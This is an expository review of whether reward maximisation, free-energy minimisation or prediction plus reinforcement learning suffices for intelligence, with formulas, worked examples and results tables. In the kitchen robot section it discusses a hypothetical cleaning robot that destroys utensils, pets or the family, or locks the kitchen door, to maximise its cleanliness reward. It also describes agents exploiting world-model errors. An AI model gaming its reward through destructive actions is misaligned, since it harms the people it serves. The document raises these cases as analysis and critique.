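These conditions guarantee that a numerical utility for histories exists, such that better gambles have higher expected utility. One could then reward the agent at each step with the change in utility. But that change might depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas RL normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting a step $t$ in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, whatever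 the futures are. They prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if utility has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$. Here $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor that can vary from step to step. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

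An everyday preference can violate the fifth condition. Someone may prefer cake to bread, but prefer bread after just eating cake. The factor $\gamma(t)$ can shrink or remove the difference between cake and bread, but cannot reverse it. A Markov reward captures this preference only if the observations include what the person has already eaten.

Bowling and colleagues use the theorem to explain two kinds of task that, as Abel and colleagues showed in 2021, no Markov reward can express. In a two-state, two-action example of one kind, the only acceptable policy takes the second action in the first state and the first action in the second state. But an agent following this policy never reaches the second state. A policy that differs only in what it would do there leads to the same experience, so no reward can rank it lower. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that goals concern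 only what happens. Their definition therefore leaves out goals about how an agent would behave in, for example, an emergency that never occurs.

In the other kind of task, the agent should take different actions in the two states, and either order is fine. If it passes through the states in turn, a Markov reward for the second choice can't depend on the first. Whichever action is worth more in the second state is therefore worth more regardless of the first choice, so the reward can't favour both acceptable policies over the unacceptable ones. This violates the fifth condition, and the remedy is the same as for the cake. Abel and colleagues showed in later work that a simple change to the state resolves the problem. The limit arises because the reward depends on too little of the past, and a designer can often make it depend on more.

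### Conflicting objectives

In the longest published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising reward may underlie intelligence but deny that the reward can always be one number. For agents with several objectives, they propose a vector with one number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

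Vamplew and colleagues respond that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a day's work can produce 10 units of speed and none of comfort, 10 of comfort and none of speed, or 4 of each. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme options always scores at least 5 and the compromise always scores 4, so no choice of weights makes the compromise the best option. The objection is correct about weighted sums, but a single reward at the end of the day, equal to the smaller of the two totals, does make the compromise best. The agent needs to keep track of both totals, so this again depends on what its state contains.

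Even this doesn't work for some goals. If safety takes absolute priority over earnings, no amount of money makes up for the slightest extra chance of an accident, and the continuity condition fails. Limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. Route A earns 1 and scores 0, while route B earns 3 and scores −1, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a daily coin flip decides whether the taxi takes its assigned route or route C, which earns nothing and scores +1. With B as the assigned route, average earnings are 1.5 and the average score is exactly zero. With A, average earnings are only 0.5, so the firm now prefers B. This violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues treat such goals as outside their account of rational preference, though people who run taxi firms may see nothing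 irrational in them. The theorem shows which condition the two sides disagree about, but not whether a rational agent has to satisfy it.

The reply also identifies a practical advantage of vector rewards. An agent that learns about each objective separately can change its behaviour almost at once when priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the combined reward may have to start learning again. However, an agent with a single reward can still learn to predict other things it observes. A kitchen robot, for example, can learn which actions break plates even if its reward doesn't list breakages separately.

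Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have many drives. To regulate salt alone, the body uses taste receptors, signals from eating and detectors that measure the concentration of the blood. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. This counts against the picture of a squirrel that maximises one quantity called satiation, but it does not show that an agent with one reward would fail to become intelligent, since many signals may have evolved because they made learning easier. The same applies to their example of someone who wants to persuade a friend without losing the friend's trust. If lost trust makes future cooperation harder, a single long-term reward already includes that loss.

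Vamplew and colleagues concede that a reward given as a single number is enough for some abilities, including imitation and the basic use of language. They add that even if it were enough for general intelligence, building such a system would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. This second argument is about which agents people should build, so it is compatible with the hypothesis.

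### The kitchen robot

Silver and colleagues also imagine a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, as judged by occasional human inspection. They suggest that it would need language to predict mess from what people say, and social intelligence to encourage children to make less of it. Glukhov replies in *Reward is not enough* (2022) that the robot could instead destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. Avoiding this requires constraints, which have to come from an intelligent person outside the system, since no one would want the robot to learn by trial and error that killing is wrong.

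This is a strong objection to the safety of a simple reward, and it grows stronger as the robot becomes more capable. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis, because a robot would have to be rather intelligent to outwit a household. Still, Glukhov's example undermines the claim by Silver and colleagues that a robot maximising cleanliness "must" have the abilities they list. An ability emerges only if nothing easier gets as much reward, and a robot that locked the kitchen door might need very few of those abilities.

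Glukhov also doubts that the robot could learn the job by trial and error in a reasonable time. It would constantly need a person to judge whether a glass was spotless, and showing it examples of good work would bring human intelligence into the training. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to learn by watching others and count those others as part of its environment, so the demonstrations would be a form of experience. But the robot would then depend on people who are already intelligent, and its success would be poor evidence that reward can produce intelligence without them.

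Glukhov raises a further objection from economics, that inventors often expect to gain little or nothing from their work and many criminals would earn more by legal means. One could reply that these people are maximising something else, such as a sense of calling, but Glukhov answers that once the reward includes every possible motive, it becomes impossible to say what anybody is maximising. Silver and colleagues accept the formal point that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour. They make the stronger claim that ordinary rewards will produce abilities even when nobody chose the rewards with those abilities in mind. Researchers can test this claim on artificial agents, whose rewards are known, but it is hard to test on people because observers have to guess their rewards.

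### Evolution as the learner

Evolution seems to offer the best evidence that reward is enough, since it selected for reproductive success and produced human beings. But if evolution counts as the learner, the hypothesis risks becoming trivial, because every intelligent animal is then a product of reward maximisation, however its mind works. An animal born with all its skills would support the hypothesis as well as one that learned everything for itself.

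Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward. They also distinguish evolution, which may explain the brain a baby starts with, from learning within a lifetime, which explains how that brain becomes an adult's. Vamplew and colleagues insist on the same distinction to argue the opposite, because an organism that evolution shaped for a single objective may pursue many others.

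Treating evolution and individual learning as separate processes keeps the hypothesis from being trivial but removes much of its best evidence. Evolution shows that selection on one measure can eventually produce general intelligence, but not that a single agent can develop it by trial and error from a blank start, because no human child starts blank. Bacteria have had the same reward for billions of years without developing general intelligence, so the reward alone can't explain why humans did. Evolution's search also took an enormous number of lifetimes, so it adds no support to the claim that maximising reward is enough in practice.

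### From the "Era of Experience" to Ineffable Intelligence

After 2021, large language models became far more general than any game-playing agent by learning mostly from human text. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, admit that earlier RL agents did not progress from simulations with clear rewards to open-ended problems, and that human data offered a way to do so. But they think human data alone will not produce superhuman ability in many important areas, because it doesn't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

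Such an agent would have one long stream of experience, perhaps lasting years, instead of short conversations. Its rewards would be grounded, meaning they measure the consequences of its actions. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is judging in advance, so the agent can never discover a recipe better than the expert can recognise. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, even though the reward comes from a person. Other grounded rewards might be exam results, a resting heart rate or the strength of a new material.

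Silver and Sutton still think that one such signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence. They grant that an agent with a single fixed reward might not do what its users want, so they suggest a neural network that turns a user's request into a reward. If asked to improve someone's fitness, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. This partly addresses the kitchen robot example, since a complaint about a broken plate could change the reward. In proposing it, Silver and Sutton also accept much of Glukhov's point that the constraints have to come from people. However, a correction made after serious harm would come too late to prevent it.

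Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, and RL then generated about 100 million more. When a computer can check every answer, experience can thus outgrow human data a thousandfold. But because AlphaProof began with the human proofs, it doesn't show that RL could have succeeded without them.

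Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience and without relying on human data. Google Cloud (2026) and the company describe this goal in their joint announcement of a computing partnership. They expect the superlearner to rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. This is bolder than the 2025 essay, in which agents learn "predominantly", not entirely, from experience.

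The precedent is again Go. Sequoia Capital, one of the company's lead investors, points to AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. With a gap of 1,300 points, the stronger player should win more than 99.9% of games. But the rules of Go are a complete simulator that takes little compute to run, and every game ends with a clear result. Nobody has a comparable simulator for the conditions under which people invented language or physics.

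*Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the London company was incorporated in November 2025 and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe, so money is not the immediate obstacle. One of the new cofounders, Junhyuk Oh, will lead its work on RL and was among the first to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. The company has also advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*. These two jobs correspond to the learning algorithm and the rich environment that the 2021 paper left unspecified.

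The company had no product in June, when Stanciuc (2026) covered the partnership in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. FutureSearch, writing after September, found no paper, demonstration or benchmark result either. Its median forecast for a first public result is November 2027. It gives a 51% chance that the result will come from games or simulated environments, and a 22% chance that nothing will appear by the end of 2028. A win in another game would add little to what AlphaZero showed. It would be more informative if an agent started without human data and learned a language, or some science, that its designers had not written into the simulation.

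## The view that minimising free energy is enough

Active inference, which grew out of Karl Friston's free energy principle, puts the goal inside the agent's model of the world, as a prediction about what the agent will observe, whereas Silver and colleagues leave the reward to somebody outside the agent. An agent that predicts warmth and feels cold can remove the mismatch by changing its prediction or walking to a fire. On this theory, perception, learning and action all minimise free energy, and its supporters think that intelligence needs no other objective.

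### From survival to inference

The free energy principle starts from the fact that living things keep their structure in a world that tends to break it down. According to *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026), the usual derivation assumes that a system and its surroundings change under regular forces plus random noise, and that in the long run they settle into a stable pattern in which some states are common and others rare. It also assumes that a boundary, made up of the system's senses and its means of acting, separates the inside from the outside, and that the two affect each other only through it.

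Friston derives from these assumptions that the system's internal and active states tend to move towards combinations that are common in the long run. A fish, for example, spends its life in water and would not survive long if it often left. Surprisal is the negative log of a state's probability, so rare states have high surprisal, and the system behaves as if it were minimising surprisal. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal.

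Friston, Ramstead and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), a white paper written at the company VERSES. They define intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for a model of the world one senses, and one of their headings is "Model evidence is all you need". They expect advanced AI to grow as intelligence does in nature, through networks of people, robots and other devices that share parts of their models, and not only through more data and larger neural networks.

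De Vries uses robot football to make the case to engineers. Language models now match experts at writing code, but a team of toddlers would probably beat the world's best humanoid robots at football. The footballer Kylian Mbappé plays far better than either without explicitly using control theory or RL, so de Vries suggests studying how the physical processes in brains produce such skill. The gap between robots and humans is real, but Mbappé doesn't knowingly minimise free energy either, so the example gives no reason to prefer one theory over another.

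### One cycle of perception, learning, planning and action

Suppose one of de Vries's robot footballers has lost sight of the ball behind an opponent. Its generative model describes how the positions of the ball and players produce camera images. When a new image arrives, the robot perceives by adjusting its belief $q(s)$ about those positions until free energy is as low as possible, just as the belief in a leaking pipe changed to fit the damp patch.

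Learning lowers the same quantity by changing the model's parameters $\theta$, such as how far a ball rolls on this pitch. In the simplest models, the agent learns by counting how often each state occurs together with each observation.

Planning is harder because the relevant images have not arrived yet. The robot uses its model to predict what each plan $u$, a sequence of actions, would lead to. It then scores the plan by its expected free energy (EFE):

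$$G(u) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{shortfall from preferences}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s|o,u)\,\|\,q(s|u)\big]}_{\text{information gain}} .$$

Lower scores are better. The distribution $\tilde p(o)$ gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers, so its logarithm serves as a reward. The information gain is how far the agent expects the observation to move its belief. A further term, which supporters call novelty, can reward information about the parameters.

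The same score can also be written as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the KL divergence between predicted and preferred observations, and ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. Switching on the light in a dark room, for example, reduces ambiguity.

Finally, the robot gives each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-G(u)}$, adjusted for habit and for how far the plan departs from what the model predicts. It selects a plan, carries out the first action, and repeats the cycle with the next image. Here it will probably step sideways to find the ball before it tries to shoot.

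De Vries sees this as an advantage over RL, where designers usually add exploration as a separate component, but grants that Bayesian forms of RL also handle uncertainty. The claimed advantage is therefore having a single objective, not an ability that RL lacks.

### What the information term adds

Suppose a reward is equally likely to be in the left or right arm of a maze, and a cue near the start reveals which. Entering the correct arm scores 1, entering the wrong arm scores −2, and entering either arm ends the trial. Everything else scores 0. We use these scores as the agent's log preferences.

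| First action | Expected reward at once | Information gain | EFE, one step | Best expected reward over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look at the cue | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 1 |
| Enter an arm | −0.5 | 0.693 | −0.193 | −0.5 |

If the agent plans one step ahead, it prefers looking at the cue to staying put by $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), which is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. A reward maximiser with the same horizon has no reason to prefer either. But if the reward maximiser plans two steps ahead and accounts for how the cue will change its beliefs, it also looks first, because it will then enter the correct arm and earn 1, whichever arm that is. Adding the information term would not change its choice.

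The information term does help an agent that plans less well. An agent that compares only fixed sequences of actions, as marginal MAP does, expects no extra reward from looking at the cue. With the term, its best plans include looking at the cue, and it can then plan again and collect the reward. The term also helps when information becomes useful only beyond the planning horizon, as often happens in a world too complicated to plan through.

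However, the term also rewards useless information. Suppose a covered coin has no bearing on the reward, and uncovering it reduces reward by 0.5. The one-step score for uncovering it is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, so the active inference agent would uncover it, while a reward maximiser would leave it covered. If the preferences were rescaled so that every reward and penalty were ten times larger, the active inference agent would leave it covered too. A designer therefore still has to decide how much reward a nat of information is worth.

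In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that an agent "cannot learn to be curious". They argue that the value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes, so no fixed mapping from observations to actions can capture it. That is true of a policy that depends only on the current observation. But a fixed policy can also take beliefs or past observations as input, and an RL agent with memory could learn such a policy, for example "look if unsure, otherwise enter the arm".

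### Whether expected free energy follows from free energy

If EFE followed from free energy alone, the information term would need no separate justification. The usual argument is that agents minimise free energy, that their actions affect only future observations, and that they must therefore minimise the free energy they expect in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, showed that this argument leads more naturally to a different quantity, which they call the free energy of the future (FEF):

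$$\mathrm{FEF}(u) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(s|o,u) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big], \qquad G(u) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(s|u) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big].$$

Here $\tilde p(o,s)$ is the agent's model of the future with its preferences built in. Ordinary free energy uses the belief the agent holds after an observation, and FEF does the same for predicted observations. EFE uses the belief the agent holds before the observation. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

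$$G(u) = \mathrm{FEF}(u) - \mathbb{E}_q\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s|o,u)\,\|\,q(s|u)\big],$$

so EFE is FEF minus the information gain, and changing which belief appears in the formula is what produces the curiosity.

Millidge and colleagues add that FEF actively discourages exploration. Free energy includes a penalty for moving a belief away from the prior, and an informative observation moves it a long way. If an agent in the maze has no preferences of its own and scores the future by its ordinary predictions, its FEF is 0.693 higher for looking at the cue than for staying put. This is because the cue is equally likely to give either of two messages, while the agent can fully predict what it will see at the start.

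Their alternative objective minimises the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This objective keeps an information term and has a clear meaning, but they chose matching a desired future as their starting point, and it does not follow from ordinary free energy. All three researchers also signed the white paper, so they were questioning the derivation from within the field.

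Several newer papers reply by changing the model instead of the objective. Nuijten and van de Laar add three "epistemic priors" to a model that already contains preferences:

- one favours plans that keep many future states open;
- one favours states that give clear observations;
- one favours observations that would change the agent's beliefs about the parameters.

Minimising the ordinary free energy of the enlarged model then minimises EFE plus a penalty for departing from the model's predictions.

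Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, rewrote such priors as entropy corrections, extra terms added to the free energy of the original model. Their version had a term for ambiguity but no separate one for novelty, and it lacked the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. In June 2026 Nuijten and colleagues supplied both. With $H$ for entropy, $u_t$ for the action at step $t$ and $F$ for the free energy of the model with preferences, the agent minimises

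$$F + \sum_t \Big( \underbrace{H[q(u_t|s_{t-1})]}_{\text{planning}} - \underbrace{H[q(s_t|s_{t-1},u_t)]}_{\text{dynamics}} + \underbrace{H[q(o_t|s_t,\theta)]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{\big(H[q(o_t|s_t)] - H[q(o_t|s_t,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{novelty}} \Big).$$

The planning correction alone gives an agent that maximises expected reward. Adding the dynamics correction gives one that minimises risk, and the full expected free energy (EFE) agent needs all four corrections. Without the planning correction, an agent's inference can assume lucky outcomes even if it includes the EFE terms. This is the same over-optimism that led the gambler to bet.

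These results show that EFE planning is a form of variational inference, but they don't answer Millidge and colleagues' objection. Nuijten and van de Laar say they constructed the priors so that EFE would appear. Reversing the sign of the novelty term in the same method would produce an agent that avoids learning, and its planning would still be variational inference. Nuijten and colleagues themselves attribute everything distinctive about active inference to the choice of entropy corrections.

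De Vries gives a physical reason for that choice. In a large agent made of many small ones, internal fluctuations average out, so the remaining uncertainty is about the environment, and the agent can act to reduce it. But the derivations de Vries cites assume that the agent responds almost deterministically, or add the epistemic priors to get a similar effect.

### Tests in small worlds

Nuijten and colleagues tested the corrections by adding them in stages in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each method. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes that it senses poorly from a distance, and one action switches its sensors to a sharper mode that stays on. In RockSample, each of three rocks may be good or bad. The agent can check a rock from a distance, sample it for a gain or a loss, or leave for a fixed reward. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among hidden dangers, and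 a scan sharpens its senses for a single step.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and dynamics | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The ambiguity term is enough in Frozen Lake because the sharp mode makes all later observations clearer. In RockSample, a check improves only one reading, so its value is the information that reading gives about the rock. Only the method with the novelty term checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones. The other methods went straight to the exit.

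Nuijten and van de Laar obtained similar results in a maze like the one above. With the epistemic priors, the agent visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward, whereas agents without them never visited it and were right about half the time. In a noisier maze, the agent could take a safe reward of 0.33, or earn 1 by consulting a cue and then reacting to wherever it landed. The agent with epistemic priors succeeded every time. Standard EFE planning, which compares fixed sequences of actions, succeeded 61% of the time, and the planning correction alone 17%. But in a larger task, where the agent had to find a key and open a door, the planning correction alone matched the epistemic priors' 89% success rate and took fewer steps (27 against 31). The agent came across the key and door as it moved around, so it didn't need a separate incentive to look for information.

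The comparisons don't include the reward maximiser from the worked example. In the June tests, the planners held their beliefs about the parameters fixed while they planned, so they couldn't take into account that checking a rock would help them decide whether to sample it. Nuijten and colleagues say that a check has no value without the novelty term, which is true of these planners but not of one that anticipates its own learning. Smith and Simmons introduced RockSample in 2004 to test planners that maximise reward while tracking their beliefs, and such planners check rocks because the results lead to better choices. The experiments therefore show that the information term can make up for a simplification in the planner, but not that maximising reward is an inadequate objective.

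The simplification may still be worth making, since anticipating every possible change of belief takes a lot of computation. But EFE planning has drawbacks too. For the simple maze, with five locations and four steps of planning, the full table of beliefs needed 180,256 numbers. Splitting the beliefs by time step makes the computing resources needed grow in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. Nuijten and Lukashchuk point out that they still grow with the square of the number of states, as they do for ordinary planning by inference. The June method is also not guaranteed to converge, and the team had to tune it separately for each environment.

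### Whether the principle excludes anything

Because preferences are priors, an observer can explain any behaviour after the fact by choosing suitable priors. A theory used this way would not predict which choice an agent will make. If an agent in the maze never looks at the cue, the observer can suppose that it strongly prefers the starting point, and if it always goes left, that it prefers the left.

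Friston and colleagues embrace this generality in the white paper, writing that "everything that exists can be described as engaging in inference" and applying the idea at every scale "from rocks to rockstars". But as with the broadest objective of Hafner and colleagues, a description that fits rocks can't be what makes an agent good at reaching goals or acquiring skills. The white paper defines intelligence as gathering evidence for a model, which makes the sufficiency claim almost true by definition. Under the ordinary meaning of intelligence, the claim has to be about agents with a model rich enough to plan with, and the free energy principle does not supply that model.

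De Vries cautions that the physics determines how a system's internal states move, but reading those states as beliefs about the outside world is "not forced by the dynamics", and several readings may fit. An engineer building a robot can simply choose one, but a scientist who wants to know whether a brain performs inference needs further evidence.

RL has the same freedom, and the claim by Silver and colleagues is testable only because it concerns ordinary rewards. Active inference also makes testable predictions once the preferences are fixed beforehand. Researchers could estimate a person's log preferences from choices in which there is nothing to learn, then offer a one-step choice between looking at the cue and staying put. A difference of 0.693 in EFE implies that the person should look twice as often as they stay, because $e^{0.693} = 2$. If they looked nine times as often as they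 stayed, that would be evidence against the model. But de Vries's full formula also includes a habit term that favours certain plans regardless of their consequences, and an unrestricted habit term could account for the discrepancy.

### From a principle to a machine

An engineer who accepts the principle still has to decide what the model contains and how to compute with it. De Vries answers the second question in detail, representing the model as a factor graph, a network in which each node links a few variables. A node combines the messages it receives with its own part of the model, sums over the variables its neighbour doesn't use, and passes the result to that neighbour. In an example with seven variables of ten values each, this reduces the computation from about a million operations to a few hundred.

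Nodes can also be set to update only when their inputs change, which suits a robot that must act before its calculations have finished. If the robot has to kick immediately, it uses its current beliefs. If its battery runs low, the nodes exchange fewer messages and the beliefs become less accurate. De Vries contrasts this with a typical RL robot, which combines separately engineered modules for vision, planning and control.

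These are reasonable arguments for an architecture, but de Vries calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated". The advantages have appeared in small experiments but not in large real-time systems, and the robot football team is only a sketch. De Vries also mostly assumes that an engineer supplies both the predictive model and the preferences. The engineer therefore has to design a preference distribution instead of a reward, even if the agent can later learn some of the distribution's parameters.

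Structure learning is the attempt to have the agent learn the model's form as well. Friston and colleagues' 2025 paper on artificial reasoning distinguishes the current state of the world, the parameters that govern it, and the model's structure, such as which variables affect which. Their method, Bayesian model reduction, starts with a flexible model and tests whether a simpler one would have explained the same data better. It needs only the two models' priors and the flexible model's posterior, so the agent doesn't have to fit each simpler model from scratch.

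Suppose an agent receives five "correct" responses in a row. A flexible model that treats every success rate as equally likely gives this a probability of 1/6. A more specific model, whose prior is equivalent to a tally of nine correct responses and one incorrect, gives it 9/14. The evidence favours the specific model by nearly four to one. The agent can also estimate how much each action would help distinguish the remaining models, and include this expected information gain in the action's EFE score.

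Friston and colleagues tried this on a puzzle with three coloured balls. The agent sees one ball at a time and has to choose a colour. The correct colour is the left ball's if the centre ball is red, the right ball's if the centre ball is blue, and green if the centre ball is green. The agent starts with a list of 81 possible rules but doesn't know which is correct. In a typical game it looks around and tries out colours until one rule is overwhelmingly more probable than the rest, and after that it makes no more mistakes.

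When the agent's choices took account of information gain about the rules and parameters, the average time to discovery across 64 games fell from 28.5 trials to 19.4. The agent settled on the wrong rule in one game, after only six trials. In one trial, after finding the answer, it used a spare move to look at the ball that no longer mattered, showing the same indifference to whether information is useful as in the covered coin example.

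The designers' assumptions reduced the possible rules to 81. If any combination of ball colours, gaze and choice could be correct, there would be $2^{432}$ possible rules. Requiring exactly one correct combination of gaze and choice for each arrangement of the balls leaves about $3 \times 10^{32}$. Requiring the answer to match the colour of one of the balls leaves 7.6 trillion, and requiring the colour at a single position to determine which ball to match leaves 81. An ideal questioner could identify one rule among 81 with seven yes-or-no answers, so the designers had done most of the search before the first trial.

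Friston and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are not a universal way to generate hypotheses. Their agent also began with a finished model of everything in the game except the rule. The ARC-AGI-3 games that inspired their work give the player no such information, and Friston and colleagues describe their method as a partial solution. Under Chollet's formula, both the list of rules and the finished model would count as prior knowledge and lower the agent's score.

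## The view that prediction plus reinforcement learning is enough

Friston and colleagues' puzzle-solving agent began with 81 rules that its designers had written. The most common approach in current AI avoids such lists. A large neural network first learns to predict a great deal of data, and RL then trains it to act on what it has learned. The network gets its knowledge from prediction and its goal from reward. This approach has two working forms: agents that learn a world model and practise inside it, and language models that developers train first on text and then on reward.

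### Practising inside a learned world model

Danijar Hafner, who also led the 2020 attempt to describe perception and action with one divergence, has developed a series of agents called Dreamer. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. At each step $t$ of a game, its world model works as follows:

1. A sequence model updates a memory $h_t$ using the previous action and the previous code, a compact summary of what the agent saw.
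2. A dynamics predictor guesses the next code, $z_t$, from the memory alone.
3. An encoder looks at the actual image $o_t$ and produces the code.
4. A decoder reconstructs the image from the code and the memory, while other networks predict the reward and whether the game continues.

This is the leaking pipe problem on a larger scale. The dynamics predictor supplies the prior, the encoder supplies the updated belief $q$, and the decoder supplies the likelihood. The free energy for one step is

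$$F_t = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\underbrace{-\ln p(o_t|h_t,z_t)}_{\text{misfit to the image}}\big] + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t|h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big]}_{\text{distance from the prediction}}.$$

DreamerV3 minimises the free energy only approximately. It stops minimising the KL term whenever that term is below 1 nat, because the encoder could otherwise make its codes easy to predict by leaving out information they should carry. It also pushes the predictor towards the encoder ten times as hard as it pushes the encoder towards the predictor.

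The agent then learns to act without looking at the game. Starting from a remembered situation, a network called the actor picks an action, and the world model predicts the next code and reward. They continue this way for 16 steps, and a second network, the critic, estimates the reward that would follow. The actor becomes more likely to take actions that turned out better than the critic expected. The actor also gets a small entropy bonus but no bonus for information gain, so only the world model is variational and the rest is fairly ordinary RL.

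Imagined practice reduces the amount of real experience an agent needs, but can't replace all of it. If the agent has never reached the top of the 30-rung ladder, its reward predictor has no basis for predicting a reward there, however many times the agent imagines the climb.

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, and it matched or beat most of the specialised methods. On 14 of the tasks, they also tested which learning signal shaped the codes. Performance depended mainly on reconstructing the inputs, and much less on predicting rewards and values. That supports the idea that prediction supplies most of the knowledge, although Yann LeCun, who also wants agents to have world models, thinks reconstructing pixels is the wrong way to learn them. DreamerV3 is a general algorithm, but it learns each task separately,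 so it is not yet a general agent. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 200 tasks to study whether a single agent can learn hundreds of tasks by interacting with them itself.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known test of Dreamer is finding a diamond in Minecraft, a video game with randomly generated worlds. The player must collect a chain of 12 items, such as wood, stone tools and an iron pickaxe, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to succeed without human data or a designed curriculum. It needed rewards for the earlier items, because its discount factor of 0.997 reduces a reward 1,000 steps away to 5% of its value, and 20 minutes of play is 24,000 steps.

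In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set Dreamer 4 the opposite challenge. It had to learn from recordings of people playing, without practising in the game itself. Its world model first learns to predict the video. The same network then learns to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, RL improves the policy in play simulated by the world model, with a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the imitation policy.

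| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 100 million steps of its own | 2,541 hours of human play |
| World model's training | Modified free energy | Filling in hidden image patches and removing added noise |
| Controls | Ready-made crafting commands, faster block breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
| Diamonds | Found in all ten training runs | Found in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes |

The last row doesn't mean that Dreamer 4 is worse, because one figure counts training runs that ever found a diamond, the other counts single episodes, and the controls differ too. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 also solves the task only occasionally, possibly because its memory is poor over long periods.

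Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent trained by imitation and built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model. Practice in imagination helped most with the hardest items. But during the test, people supplied part of the long-range plan through a fixed series of prompts specifying which item the agent should pursue next.

In the later phases of training, half of the sequences came from successful attempts at a task. Hafner and colleagues left these out when training the model to predict what happens next, to avoid "optimistic generations". A world model trained mostly on successes would predict that risky actions usually work, like the gambler who assumed good luck.

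The most promising result for the wider approach is that the model could learn mostly from video without any record of the player's actions. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours included actions, the model achieved 85% or 100% of the benefit of having them all, depending on the measure of image quality. It also achieved 76% or 80% of the full benefit when predicting the effects of actions in two parts of the game where it had seen video but no action records. This suggests that an agent could learn how the world works from ordinary internet video and need only a little data on its own controls.

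Embo (2026), a robotics company with team members who worked on Dreamer, is betting $110 million on that idea. It plans to pretrain one model on internet video, fine-tune it on data from humanoid robots and then train it with RL. The company says that world models "unlock a path to general robots", but its November 2026 announcement gave no results. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) reports that a model pretrained on internet-scale video can pursue goals in the game that it had not seen before they were requested.

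The main danger is that the world model will be wrong. If each imagined step is right 99% of the time, a 16-step sequence is entirely right 85% of the time, but a 1,000-step sequence almost never is. RL makes this worse because it searches for actions with high predicted reward, including actions that look good only because of the model's mistakes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this model exploitation. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed model fails most often in situations that arise only after training has changed the policy. One remedy is to try the new policy in the real world and update the model with the results, but Dreamer 4 was designed to avoid real-world practice.

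### Pretraining as compression

Language models follow a similar recipe with text in place of video. In pretraining, the model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over a text $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

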